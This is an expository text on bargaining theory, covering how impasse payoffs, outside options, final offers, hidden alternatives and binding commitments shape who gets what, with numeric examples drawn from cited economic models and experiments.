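In their survey, Binmore and colleagues recommend that the disagreement point in wage talks be what each side receives during a strike. Suppose a worker produces 100 a day, the firm earns nothing from her job during a strike, and both sides are equally patient. If she can earn 30 a day from casual work until the strike ends, her wage will be 65. If the 30 comes from a permanent job that she can take only by resigning, her wage will be 50. Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom later built a model of wages around this distinction.

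Both kinds of fallback matter in marriage. Muthoo treats life in an uncooperative marriage as the impasse and divorce as the exit. If the couple has 100 to divide, and the impasse is worth 30 to the wife and 10 to the husband, she gets 60 and he gets 40. But if divorce is worth 65 to him, he gets 65 and she gets 35, and making the impasse easier for her no longer raises her share. This may be why Muthoo suggests both improving state child care, which makes a wife less dependent on her husband's cooperation, and making divorce somewhat more painful.

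### The same fallbacks under each reading

The table gives Ruth's share of 100 when both sides are equally patient, neutral about risk and quick to make offers. In the column for breakdown with impatience, the breakdown rate equals their discount rate. In the plain breakdown column, delay itself does not make a deal worth less to either side.

| Ruth's fallback | Karl's fallback | Impasse payoffs | Breakdown payoffs | Breakdown payoffs, with impatience | Outside options |
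|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 0 | 65 | 65 | 57.5 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 65 | 60 |
| 10 | 40 | 35 | 35 | 42.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| 25 | 70 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 38.8 | 30 |

If a deal is worth making and Karl's fallback is the larger one, Ruth always does better when both fallbacks are outside options than when both are impasse payoffs. With outside options, she gets either half of the surplus or everything that Karl's option leaves over. With impasse payoffs, the two split the difference, which gives her less than either amount. A stronger party therefore gains by arranging to receive its fallback during the talks, and a weaker party gains by preventing this.

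The weaker side's own fallback also matters more if the two sides receive their fallbacks during a deadlock than if they have to leave to collect them. When Karl's fallback is 70, raising Ruth's from 10 to 25 adds 7.5 to her share in the first case but nothing in the second. Experimenters have tested whether real bargainers also treat a forced breakdown differently from an optional exit.

### Sorting a real case

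Three questions usually settle which calculation to use:

1. Who or what would end the talks? If one side would have to choose to end them, its alternative is an outside option. If chance would end them, the alternative is a breakdown payoff.
2. Could the parties still make the same deal afterwards? If they could, the talks haven't really ended, and whatever they receive is an impasse payoff.
3. What does each side receive or lose while the talks continue?

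In *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, Wickelgren (2004) bases a test for legal threats on whether the parties can reverse them. In one example, a miner has promised to put back the topsoil on a farmer's land, which would cost the miner $30,000 and is worth only $8,000 to the farmer. If a court lets the farmer insist on the work, how much will the miner pay to be released?

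Ian Ayres and Kristin Madison, two legal scholars, had split the difference and arrived at $19,000. Wickelgren's answer is $8,000. Once the soil is back, the farmer has nothing left to sell, so he would rather take $8,000 than carry out his threat. The miner loses nothing while they talk and has no reason to offer more. This assumes that the miner knows what the soil is worth to the farmer and can still make an offer before the work begins.

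Dividing the work into stages doesn't change this, as long as there is a last stage. In another of Wickelgren's examples, the work has two stages that cost 15 each, and the party who owes it can pay damages of 27 instead. She might threaten to start working to get a cheaper settlement. But after the first stage, the other side can demand 15 to release her from the second. She would then have spent 30 in total, so she does better to pay the 27.

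Suppose a contract requires a coal delivery every month, and each delivery gives the buyer a gain of 2 and the seller a loss of 10. If both have a monthly discount factor of 0.9, endless deliveries are worth 20 to the buyer and cost the seller 100. Deliveries continue while the two sides negotiate an end to the contract, and a month without agreement leaves them in the same position as before. The gains and losses are therefore impasse payoffs, and the seller pays the buyer 60, halfway between 20 and 100, to end the contract.

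The seller in this example can also break the contract and pay damages of 80. This outside option doesn't bind, because settling for 60 is cheaper. If the damages were only 40, she would pay no more than 40 to settle.

A court order against a harmful business can be harder to classify. If the business can reopen as soon as the two sides agree, the quiet the neighbours enjoy during the talks counts as an impasse payoff. But Wickelgren notes that a closure may drive customers away permanently. Enforcing the order then reduces what the owner would pay the neighbours to lift it.

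## Who may walk away, and at what moment

Even when nobody leaves by accident, the outcome depends on when a party can leave. In the game where Ruth had an outside option of 60 and got exactly 60, each side could leave only just after refusing an offer. Ruth therefore had to hear an offer from Karl before she could leave, so Karl, in the words of Binmore and colleagues, "always has a last chance to save the situation", which he did by offering 60. Ruth could not demand 90 and leave as soon as Karl refused, before he could make a better offer.

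### Bazaars and telephone markets

Avner Shaked allowed Ruth to leave at that moment in *Opting Out*, a 1987 paper published in 1994. He contrasted bazaars with "hi-tech" markets, where traders make binding deals quickly over the telephone. A customer who walks away from a stall can still hear the stallholder call out a lower price, whereas a dealer whose offer is refused over the telephone can hang up and call somebody else.

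Such a dealer can make a final offer, meaning that if the other side refuses, the dealer can leave for good before any counter-offer. Unless Ruth has bound herself in advance to leave if Karl refuses, her final offer is credible only if she would then rather leave than stay.

Suppose only Ruth can leave, and only after Karl refuses one of her offers. Karl makes the first offer, he gets nothing if she leaves, and δ is 0.9. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) present this version of Shaked's game in *Bargaining and markets*, and Adamuz Peña's *Essays on Bargaining with Outside Options* gives the outcome for each value of the outside option.

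An outside option worth less than 42.6 to Ruth does not change the outcome. After a refusal, she can wait for Karl's next offer, which in ordinary haggling would be 47.4, worth 42.6 to her now. If she expected a higher offer, she would have even less reason to leave. The general cut-off is δ²/(1 + δ), which approaches half the surplus as the time between offers shrinks, so poor options still don't help her.

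If Ruth's option is worth more than 81, she will leave when Karl rejects her demand, whatever she expects from staying. Staying could get her at most the whole 100 when she next proposes, two rounds later, which is worth 81 now (δ² in general). Karl therefore accepts even a demand for the whole 100, and when he makes the first offer he has to give her 90. An option of 85 gets her 90 here but only 85 in the bazaar.

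There are many equilibria when Ruth's option is worth between 42.6 and 81 out of a surplus of 100. If her option is worth a fraction b of the surplus, there is an equilibrium for every share she could get from b/δ to δ. With an option of 60, she could get anything from 66.7 to 90.

At the lower end, both sides expect Ruth to stay after a refusal and get 66.7 in the next round. That is worth exactly 60 now, so she has no reason to leave. At the upper end, both expect her to leave, so she could demand all 100 on her turn, and Karl offers her 90 to settle first. Her threat to leave is credible if both also expect that staying would expose it as a bluff and that she would then settle for 66.7 a round later. Cunyat explains that the outcome depends on what the players believe would happen if the talks went on. When offers are rapid, Ruth can get anything from 60 to the full 100.

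### When either side can leave after any refusal

Ruth's option had to be fairly good to matter in Shaked's game. Ponsatí and Sákovics (1998) showed in *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options* that if both players can leave after any refusal, there is a range of equilibrium outcomes even when leaving is worth zero to both. With δ = 0.9, Karl can get anything from 10 to 100 if he makes the first offer.

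Karl can credibly threaten to leave, even if he would get nothing by leaving, when both players expect any proposer to leave after a refusal. Suppose he demands everything and Ruth refuses. If he stays, she makes the next offer and can demand everything, backed by the same threat. Since staying would also get him nothing, he loses nothing by leaving, and so Ruth accepts his demand.

Even a tiny outside option makes Karl prefer leaving to staying, so the result does not depend on how he breaks a tie. If leaving is worth 1 to Karl, he can have that 1 now, or he can stay and let Ruth hold him down to the same 1 a round later, when it is worth only 0.9.

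Karl gets only 10 if the expectations favour Ruth instead. If she expects him to stay after she refuses and give her everything in the next round, she won't take less than 90 now. The nearly even split from ordinary haggling is also an equilibrium. The outside option principle therefore describes one possible outcome of this game, but no longer the only one.

Some of the equilibria are also very wasteful. By Adamuz Peña's formula for delayed agreements, Ruth and Karl could reject each other's offers for 15 rounds and then split the surplus equally, by which time delay would have destroyed 79 per cent of its value. Each puts up with this because trying to settle sooner would shift expectations in the other's favour. Karl, for instance, would get only 10 by trying to settle at the start, slightly less than 50 is worth after 15 rounds. When offers come faster, so that δ = 0.99, delay can destroy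 even more of the surplus, about 98 per cent.

When the options are worth something and offers come quickly, each side can get anything from the value of its own option to the surplus minus the value of the other's option. The outcome is unique only if the two options add up to nearly the whole surplus. At δ = 0.9, options of 60 and 35 are enough to make it unique, and whoever proposes first then gets everything except the value of the other side's option.

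In *Randomly Available Outside Options in Bargaining*, chance determines whether the players can leave after a refusal. Even with this uncertainty, options of moderate value produce a range of outcomes, some with delay. If the options are very valuable, delay can be efficient, because the parties are waiting for a chance to take them.

Requiring both sides' consent does not help either. Adamuz Peña describes a model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti in which the outside option is an arbitrator whom the parties can call in only if both agree. Suppose the arbitrator would award Ruth 70 and Karl 30, and would cost each of them 1. Karl can veto arbitration and hold out for an even split, but he will consent if both expect a veto to leave him with only 31 in the next round. That 31 is worth 27.9 now, less than the 29 he would get from arbitration after the cost. A deal close to the arbitrator's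 award is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the ordinary split.

### From 40 to 10

Final offers are most dangerous for a party that depends on the other side having a mediocre alternative. Suppose Ruth and Karl are dividing 100, and Ruth can leave for 60 and Karl for 10. If they exchange offers rapidly, as in a bazaar, Ruth gets 60 and Karl gets the remaining 40.

Now suppose either of them can leave after any refusal. Ruth offers Karl 10 and says the offer is final. If he refuses, she can leave and get 60 at once. If she expects Karl to offer her 60 in the next round, as he would in a bazaar, then at δ = 0.9 staying is worth only 54 to her now, so her threat to leave is credible. Karl can work this out, so he takes the 10.

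Karl could get more than 10 if both expected him to offer Ruth at least 66.7 in the next round, because she would then stay to hear the offer. So Ruth's ability to make final offers can leave him with a share of 10, but it doesn't have to. He is certain to get 10 if Ruth makes only one offer and the talks end there.

| When the parties can leave (rapid offers) | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 50 |
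| Only after refusing the other's offer | 60 | 40 |
| After any refusal | 60 to 90 | 10 to 40 |
| After Ruth's single take-it-or-leave-it offer | 90 | 10 |

Final offers also change what Karl should try to improve. In the bazaar, only Ruth's option affected his share. If he faces an offer he believes is final, raising his own option from 10 to 20 gets him 20. A fall in Ruth's option from 60 to 20 would raise the most he could hope for from 40 to 80, but it may do nothing for him, because there would still be an equilibrium in which he got 10.

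Laboratory subjects respond to this difference in timing, though not quite as purely selfish bargainers would. Sloof (2005), in an experiment also called *Opting Out*, compared a bazaar with a market in which proposers could leave too. In theory, the first proposer should get significantly more when proposers can leave, because the responder can no longer gain much by threatening delay. The results fitted this prediction once Sloof allowed for the many subjects who disliked unequal outcomes.

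### A worker with a rival offer

Final offers can also help the party with less to fall back on, if that party is the one who can make them. In *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation*, Chen, Ko and Li (2018) study an employed worker who receives a better offer elsewhere. The worker and the firm take turns proposing a new wage, and the worker can resign after either side refuses a proposal. The old wage continues while they negotiate.

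If both sides are patient enough, any wage from the outside offer up to the full net surplus can be an equilibrium. The net surplus is what the firm gains by keeping this worker instead of hiring a replacement, before it pays the wage. In the bazaar version, the firm would only have to match the outside offer.

In another version of Muthoo's example, with new invented figures, the university economist earns 50,000, has an offer of 60,000, and is worth 100,000 a year more to the university than a replacement. With δ = 0.9, the current round counts for a tenth of the value of her future pay and all later rounds for the other nine tenths. If she expects the university to match her offer in the next round, staying is worth an average of 59,000 a year to her, so she would rather resign now and get 60,000. She can therefore demand 100,000, and the university will pay.

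One round earlier, she wouldn't resign, because she would be about to get 100,000. But waiting would mean another round at her old wage, so she would settle for 95,000. A round before that, she would settle for 90,500, and before that for about 86,500. Fifteen rounds back, the figure is down to about 60,300. That is so close to her outside offer that, one round earlier, she would again rather resign than wait for it. She can then demand 100,000 again, and the pattern repeats. Chen and colleagues call this a wage expectation cycle. Her pay depends on where in the cycle she and the university start talking, not just on the size of her outside offer.

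The model also has equilibria in which the worker leaves, which never happens in the bazaar version when the parties know each other's options and have a deal worth making. In practice, parties that threaten to leave sometimes do. Chen and colleagues cite two firms that had the option of moving to Mexico. Volvo Trucks used it to get its union in Virginia to accept much lower wages, while Halliburton left Maryland after the other side rejected its offers.

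### When only the surplus shrinks

The principle can fail even if nobody can make a final offer. The earlier calculations assumed that delay reduced the value of a deal and the value of leaving in the same proportion. In *Outside Options in a Bargaining Model with Decay*, Dalmazzo (1992) considers patient bargainers whose surplus decays while they talk. The outside options then affect the outcome, which approaches split-the-difference as the time between offers shrinks.

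Suppose Karl needs Ruth to pick a crop worth 100. The crop loses 1 in value every time one of them refuses an offer, but otherwise neither minds waiting. Ruth has another job worth 30, which will stay open, and Karl has no other picker.

After 70 refusals, the crop would be worth 30, and Ruth and Karl would gain nothing from a deal. One round earlier, it would be worth 31. Whoever was proposing then could offer the other side what it would get by waiting and keep the extra 1. In the round before that, the other side would be proposing and could keep the next 1. If we work back to the start, each side gets 35 of the 70 units that delay would destroy. Ruth gets 65 and Karl gets 35, although her option is worth less than half the crop and she is far from leaving. With the options of 60 and 10 from the earlier example, Ruth would get 75 and Karl 25.

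Dalmazzo suggests that this result can justify using outside options as the disagreement point in wage models, the practice that Binmore, Shaked and Sutton called naive. But this requires the worker's alternative to keep its value during the talks, and many jobs don't. If Ruth's other job were also seasonal, a week spent arguing with Karl would cost her a week's pay there as well. If both jobs lost value in the same proportion, her 30 would again have no effect. Dalmazzo's result fits better when the alternative is a fixed sum that stays available, such as a standing offer to buy a piece of equipment.

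### Reading a real negotiation

Which model fits depends on what can happen in the minutes or days after a refusal. If the parties are in the same room, or a contract requires notice before either can withdraw, the side that refuses can usually make another proposal before the other leaves. Bargaining with an employer who will withdraw a job offer at midnight, or with a buyer who can hang up and call a competitor, is closer to Shaked's telephone market.

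A weaker party can sometimes get its last chance back by attaching a counter-offer to its refusal. If Karl says "no, but you can have 65", Ruth hears the offer before she can leave and has to choose between 65 and her outside option of 60. This works only if she can't avoid hearing him. The rules for the talks therefore matter a good deal to Karl, such as a promise that neither side will leave until a day after the latest proposal. In the example with options of 60 and 10, an enforceable rule like this could be worth 30 to him, and he would need to raise his own option from 10 to 40 to do as well without it.

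When either side can leave after any refusal, the sizes of their outside options determine only a range of possible agreements. Karl may then learn more from Ruth's past behaviour than from another estimate of her option. If she has walked out on other people after a single refusal, he has reason to expect her to do it again, and that expectation can be enough to make him accept her final offer.

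## Alternatives that depend on other deals or are hidden from the other side

So far we have assumed that Ruth could leave for a fixed 60 and that Karl knew it. Real alternatives are often vaguer. A second buyer may be interested but not have named a price, and Karl may have only Ruth's word that this buyer exists.

### When the alternative is another bargain

Suppose Ruth is selling a boat that she has no use for. It is worth h to Karl and a smaller amount, l, to Lena. In Abreu and Manea's model, Ruth picks one buyer to talk to in each round, and a coin toss decides whether she or the buyer names a price. If they don't agree, she picks again. All three are equally patient and know what the boat is worth to each buyer.

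If Lena had made a fixed offer of l, the outside option principle would give a price of max(h/2, l), the larger of half Karl's value and all of Lena's. With h = 1.5 and l = 1, the price would be 1. But Lena hasn't offered 1, and she would like to pay much less.

When rounds are short, the price is still 1 in a Markov perfect equilibrium, where nobody's behaviour depends on what happened in earlier rounds. Ruth almost always goes to Karl, so Lena expects to end up without a boat and will pay nearly 1 if Ruth does approach her. Karl has to match that price.

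But people do react to what happened earlier. When Abreu and Manea allow for this, the price can approach any value from h/2 to h (0.75 to 1.5 in the example).

The low prices arise when both buyers expect Ruth to come back to whomever she talked to last. Karl can then refuse a high price with little risk of losing the boat. Switching to Lena doesn't help Ruth, because once they start talking, Lena will also expect Ruth to come back to her. At δ = 0.99, the lowest price requires Ruth to return to Karl with certainty and to Lena with a probability of 98 per cent. Lena then agrees to pay at most about 0.76, the same as Karl, although the boat is worth 1 to her. Ruth gets 0.75 on average, which is what she would get if Lena didn't exist and the least she can get in any equilibrium.

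The high prices come from Ruth's threat to waste Karl's time. Suppose that whenever Karl refuses an offer, Ruth spends the next T rounds in fruitless talks with Lena before returning to him. When Ruth refuses, she and Karl try again in the next round. A refusal by Karl therefore delays their next attempt by T + 1 rounds instead of one, much as if he were T + 1 times as impatient as she is. As rounds get shorter, the price approaches (T + 1)/(T + 2) of Karl's value. This limit is 1.125 when T = 2 and 1.4 when T = 13.

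Ruth's threat is credible because she does better by waiting out the delay. If she returned early, all three would expect the ordinary price of 1. Lena can't tempt her to stop waiting, since Lena would pay at most 1 and Ruth expects more from Karl.

This would work even if the boat were worth only 0.1 to Lena. Ruth could use up time by bargaining with her, and the price could still be anything from 0.75 to 1.5. In other equilibria, Ruth sometimes sells to Lena even though Karl values the boat more, or actual delays destroy part of the surplus.

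Abreu and Manea found two conditions that together bring the price back to max(h/2, l):

- A failed meeting with a buyer must not hugely increase that buyer's chance of getting the good relative to the other buyer's. This rules out the extreme loyalty behind the low prices.
- The seller must never approach a buyer hoping that the talks will fail. This rules out the fruitless talks with Lena.

Rationality requires neither condition, though both sound reasonable, and Abreu and Manea leave researchers to judge which one fits a given market. A seller who has dealt with one customer for years may well keep going back to that customer. In the example, such loyalty is worth up to 0.25 to Karl.

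If Ruth meets one of the two buyers at random in each round, with even odds, the range of possible prices narrows. She can no longer promise to stay with one buyer or arrange to avoid Karl. When l is below h/2, the only possible price in the limit is h/2. With h = 1.5 and l = 1, the lowest price that Abreu and Manea could construct is about 0.96, and they proved that no price below 0.875 is possible. The top of the range is still 1.5. Each time Karl refuses an offer, he has an even chance of losing the boat, because Ruth may meet Lena next and can sell to her at once.

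| Boat worth 1.5 to Karl | Price if it is worth 1 to Lena | Price if it is worth 0.5 to Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Outside option principle | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ruth chooses whom to meet | 0.75 to 1.5 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Chance decides whom she meets | about 0.96 (perhaps slightly less) to 1.5 | 0.75 |

The predicted price of 1 also requires Ruth to be free to switch buyers after a refusal. If the buyer who refuses always makes the next offer, she can't expect more than 0.75 from Karl, because he can delay any sale to Lena.

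### Alternatives that rest on each other

With more people in the market, claims about alternatives can become circular. Talamàs (2019), in *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, imagines business graduates who ask a Wall Street firm for a certain wage because Main Street firms pay it, when Main Street firms pay it only because Wall Street firms do. If neither wage has any other basis, the graduates have no real alternative to point to.

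Under Talamàs's test, a person can claim the most they could justify in any one partnership without mentioning their own outside option, as long as the partner gets at least what the partner can claim elsewhere. In one example, a chef and a maître d' can earn 100 together, a chef and a manager 80, a cook and a maître d' 60, and a cook and a manager 50. New people of each type keep arriving, and nobody earns anything alone.

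The chef and the maître d' split their 100 equally, since neither could get 50 from anybody else without using this deal as leverage. To work with a chef, a manager has to match the chef's 50, which leaves the manager 30. To work with a manager, a cook has to match that 30, which leaves the cook 20. If high-end restaurants become slightly more profitable, so that the top pair earns 104, the chef gets 52, the manager's share falls to 28 and the cook's rises to 22. If cooks and managers become slightly more productive together, the cook gets the whole gain and the chef gets nothing extra. The effects of small changes therefore spread from people with better opportunities to those with worse ones, but not the other way.

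The same test gives a different price for Ruth's boat. If there were a steady supply of boats and of buyers like Karl and Lena, Ruth and Karl would split the 1.5 equally, at a price of 0.75. Lena would also pay 0.75, but no more. She was willing to pay 1 earlier only because she was about to miss the only boat. A rival bidder raises the price much more when losing would leave them with nothing.

### Why a hidden option may not count

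Now suppose Ruth's option is a fixed sum again, but only she knows how much it is. She and Karl have 100 to share, he has no alternative, and hers is worth either 10 or 60. If Karl knew which, he would pay her 50 in the first case and 60 in the second. Since he doesn't, Ruth will say it is worth 60 either way. An arrangement that always ends in a deal therefore has to pay her the same in both cases, and it has to pay at least 60 or she will leave when her option is worth 60.

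Van Damme and Lang (2024) generalize this result in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*. Suppose everyone knows that some deal is better for both sides than no deal, and only the fallbacks are private. If the two fallbacks are statistically independent and a procedure always produces an efficient deal, a party's expected payoff cannot depend on the true value of its fallback. A procedure here means any way of turning what the parties say into an outcome, including haggling and arbitration.

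Ruth's claim seems more believable if her fallback tends to be good when Karl's is bad. Karl knows his own is bad, so he has some reason to believe her. But the result still holds if there are only two parties, every combination of fallbacks is possible, and the total they share doesn't depend on how they divide it.

The proof treats the parties' claims as moves in a game. If a deal is certain and the total is fixed, one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side can then play in a way that guarantees it some average payoff, and the two guarantees add up to the total. Ruth never has to accept less than her guarantee, whatever her option is worth. If she got more than that with one of her possible options, Karl's average would fall below his own guarantee, and he could do better by switching to the play that secures it. So she gets exactly her guarantee with every option.

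If both sides know that exactly one of them has a good outside option, a lie by one side makes their claims contradict each other, so an arbitrator can discourage lying by cancelling the deal whenever the claims conflict. Payoffs can also depend on the true values of the fallbacks when there are three or more parties and their fallbacks are related.

Claims can also affect the deal if the parties accept some risk that the talks fail. Suppose Ruth gets 50 if she says her option is worth 10. If she says 60, she gets 60 with a probability of 80 per cent, and otherwise the talks collapse. If her option is really worth 10, lying gets her 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50, so she gains nothing. But if she was telling the truth, a collapse wastes 40. Once she has taken the risk, both parties would rather make a deal than let the talks collapse, and if she expects that, lying is no longer risky. This is why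 van Damme and Lang doubt that inefficient procedures would survive when the parties can renegotiate.

Equal gains are even harder to achieve. If the fallbacks are independent and private, a procedure that always gives both sides the same expected gain over their true fallbacks ends in disagreement, except perhaps when both sides have their worst possible fallback. Splitting the difference therefore fails in almost every case where each side must be trusted to report its own fallback.

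In *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury urged negotiators to improve their best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA, because a better one gives them more power. Van Damme and Lang call this advice incomplete, since an improvement the other side can't see may not change the deal. Karl's beliefs about what Ruth's option might be worth can matter more than its actual value. If he always pays 60 to be safe, Ruth gains 10 from his uncertainty when her option is worth only 10.

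Karl won't always make the safe offer. If he thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that her option is worth 60, offering her 60 leaves him with 40 for certain. Offering an equal split gets him 50 nine times out of ten, or 45 on average, if she accepts 50 whenever her option is poor. So he may knowingly risk losing a deal that would have benefited them both, just as a government that misjudges its rival's strength may end up in a war.

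When one party's alternative is hidden, the loss can fall entirely on the party without one. Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, considers a good that everyone knows is worth 1 to the buyer, whose outside option is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The seller charges about 0.5, and half of all buyers leave. If the seller could see that a buyer's option was worth 0.9, they would trade at 0.1. The buyer gets 0.9 either way, so only the seller loses. On average, the seller earns 0.25, compared with 0.375 if she could see every buyer's option.

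### Options that harm their owner

*Strategic Delay in Bargaining* says that "words must be backed up by actions," and waiting can be one such action. A seller who values her house highly has little to gain from a sale, so she loses little by waiting, while a seller who is desperate to sell loses a lot. A long delay can therefore be evidence of a strong position.

An outside option can spoil this kind of evidence and leave its owner worse off, as Wickelgren (2009) showed in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*. Suppose a seller can't tell buyers who value a good at 100 from those who value it at 60. With full information and equal patience, the prices would be 50 and 30. Without an outside option, the seller can sometimes still get these prices, because high-value buyers pay 50 at once, while low-value buyers prove their value by waiting and then pay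 30.

The wait has to be long enough to stop high-value buyers from pretending to be low-value ones. A high-value buyer gains 50 by paying 50 now and would gain 70 by paying 30 later, so the delay must reduce the value of a deal to at most 50/70, or about 71 per cent. The 30 that a low-value buyer pays is then worth at most 21.4 to the seller.

If the seller can sell on the open market for 25, they would rather do that than wait for a deal worth 21.4 when a buyer doesn't accept at once. A low-value buyer must therefore shorten the delay so that the deal is still worth 25 to the seller. But a shorter delay makes it more attractive for high-value buyers to pretend. If the delay reduces a deal to 25/30, or 83 per cent, of its value, pretending is worth 58.3 to them, and they won't pay more than 41.7 at once. In this simplified version, the seller gains 3.6 from each low-value buyer but loses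 at least 8.3 from each high-value one.

The seller can't recover the loss by threatening to use the open market. Wickelgren's earlier *The Effect of Outside Options on Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* notes that a buyer who can make one last offer as the seller leaves will always beat the market price. It also suggests that makers of specialised products might deliberately reduce their products' value to other customers, even at some cost.

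Having outside options can also hurt buyers. Suppose first that they have none, and that a seller makes all the offers without knowing how much each buyer values the good. The buyers who value it most buy first, so the seller is tempted to cut the price for the rest. Buyers foresee this and hold out for the cut. According to the Coase conjecture, if offers are frequent, the price therefore falls almost at once to the lowest value that any buyer might place on the good.

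Board and Pycia (2014) showed in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture* that the conjecture fails when buyers can go elsewhere. The seller then charges the monopoly price and never lowers it, even if the buyers' options are worth very little. The seller would never offer the buyer who gains least from the good a better deal than that buyer's outside option, so this buyer leaves immediately instead of waiting. The same reasoning then applies to whichever remaining buyer gains least. Everyone therefore buys or leaves in the first round, and the seller has no reason to lower the price later.

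*Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining* (Chang, Kim and Lim, 2026) works through an example in which the buyer values the good at between 50 and 400 and the discount factor δ is 0.8. Without an outside option, the seller's price starts at about 122 and drops to 86, 62, 51 and finally 50. If buyers have an option worth 50, the price stays at 175. A buyer who values the good at 300 gains 178 without the option and 125 with it. Only buyers with low values are better off with the option, because they can take the 50. The seller's average profit rises from 76.2 to 87.5.

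Fanning points out that the result depends heavily on the seller making every offer. If buyers could sometimes make one, they could hope to get more than their outside option by staying. The result also has the odd implication that buyers would never enter the talks if they knew in advance what the good was worth to them and could take their outside option beforehand.

The laboratory results were the opposite. Chang and colleagues had 196 students play the game with no outside option or with one worth 50 or 60. Sellers earned 63.4 on average when buyers had an option and 78.3 when they didn't. Many buyers with an option refused the first offer but stayed in the talks, which nobody should do in theory. They had good reason to stay, because sellers typically cut the price by about 43 after a first offer of 200, while the theory allows a cut of at most 15.

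The sellers understood pricing. When they could make only one offer, they asked for 167 on average, close to the best price of 175. But they failed to follow the long chain of reasoning about who would still be there in the next round. With real bargainers, an outside option may therefore be safer to have than Board and Pycia's result suggests.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), written by a co-author of a test that decisively rejected the Coase conjecture, reports that two explanations remain. Either sellers can commit to not cutting prices, or buyers' outside options keep prices up. The co-authors disagree about which is right.

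### Checking an alternative

Before entering an alternative in the calculation, it helps to ask three things about it.

1. Who else would deal? There should be a particular partner with a reason to want the deal. If that partner's interest depends on the very bargain in question, as with Main Street and Wall Street, the alternative doesn't count.
2. On what terms? Work out the other bargain first, using its own surplus and the partner's own alternatives. The most the partner could afford to pay is the right figure only if somebody else is competing for the deal. People who plan to flee to a rival AI, for example, need to know what the rival would demand of them.
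3. What evidence does the other side have? A written offer it can verify is worth much more than a claim. Without evidence, the owner should expect the other side to act on its own estimate. The other side may also gain by investigating. If Karl thinks Ruth's option is equally likely to be worth 10 or 60, he does best to pay 60 to be safe. Learning the truth beforehand would save him 10 half the time, so he should be willing to spend up to 5 on finding out.

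## Bargainers who can bind themselves in advance

So far, Karl could ignore any threat that Ruth would rather not carry out, such as leaving for 30. But Ruth may be able to arrange things beforehand so that she would have to leave, or would want to.

### The power to bind oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) describes a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows this, announcing that he won't go higher doesn't help the buyer. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so he would rather go without the house. The house then sells for $16,000 if the seller has no better offer.

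Few people make such bets, but Schelling describes more ordinary ways to get the same effect. A company can send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. Union leaders can stir up their members so much that the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted less than $2 an hour. In both cases, the negotiators gain from being less free to give way.

Real commitments are hard to make. Binmore and colleagues define a commitment as an action that irreversibly limits a person's later choices, and they leave commitments out of their basic model because they doubt that people can often make them. Even the bet can be undone. The third person wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer them a small sum to release the buyer, and ordinary haggling can resume.

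Now suppose Ruth, who has no outside option, can bind herself before the talks to accept no less than 90 of the 100, and Karl can see that she has done so. If Karl can get 5 by leaving, he does better to take the 10 she leaves him. If he can get 15 by leaving, he walks out and she gets nothing, so the most she can get in that case is 85.

| Karl's outside option | Karl's share in ordinary haggling | Karl's best reply to a binding demand for 90 | Most that Ruth can get by binding herself |
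|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | accept 10 | 95 |
| 15 | 50 | leave with 15 | 85 |
| 30 | 50 | leave with 30 | 70 |
| 60 | 60 | leave with 60 | 40 |

In ordinary haggling, it makes no difference to Karl whether his option is worth 5 or 30, but if his opponent can bind herself in advance, any increase in its value matters because he may get only what the option is worth.

Ruth also has reason to be careful if she doesn't know how much his option is worth. If it is equally likely to be worth 5 or 15, a demand for 95 succeeds half the time and brings her 47.5 on average, while a demand for 85 always succeeds. She should ask for 95 only if she is at least 89 per cent sure that his option is worth 5.

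### When both sides make binding demands

Karl may be able to bind himself too. Nash studied this case in 1953 with a game in which both players name their demands at the same moment and can't change them. If the demands add up to no more than the surplus, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise each gets a fallback.

Any split that gives each player at least their fallback can be an equilibrium of this game, as in haggling if empty threats are allowed. For example, demands of 90 and 10 are best replies to each other, and so are demands of 50 and 50. Both players demanding everything and getting no deal is also an equilibrium, since neither could do better by changing only their own demand.

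Nash narrowed down the possible outcomes by assuming that the players are slightly unsure how much there is to share. Suppose Ruth's fallback is 30 and Karl's is zero. If Ruth raises her demand x a little, she gets more when the demands fit, but they are more likely to clash, and she loses x − 30 if they do. If Karl raises his demand y by the same amount, his gain and the added risk are the same, but he loses y in a clash. Both will therefore keep their demands only if x − 30 = y. The demands add up to about 100, so Ruth gets about 65 and Karl about 35.

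This is the split-the-difference rule, which the outside option principle was supposed to replace. It applies here because if the players make incompatible demands, both get their fallbacks and neither can make another offer.

In practice, the demands may well clash. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, each bound by their own letter once they sign it. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford, bargainers can back down from their demands, but they face a penalty whose size they don't know when they make those demands. Binmore and colleagues report that deadlock can occur in this model, and that a larger penalty need not make it less likely.

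The effect of a commitment also depends on how long it lasts. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models bargaining in which both sides can visibly bind themselves at a small cost, but only for one round. The proposer doesn't commit, because making an offer is enough. The responder commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather give up than wait another round. At δ = 0.9, the first proposer therefore gets 47.4 instead of the 52.6 they would get without commitment, and the two sides still agree at once. This small difference disappears as offers come faster. Ruth's demand for 90 was powerful because she couldn't reconsider it in the next round.

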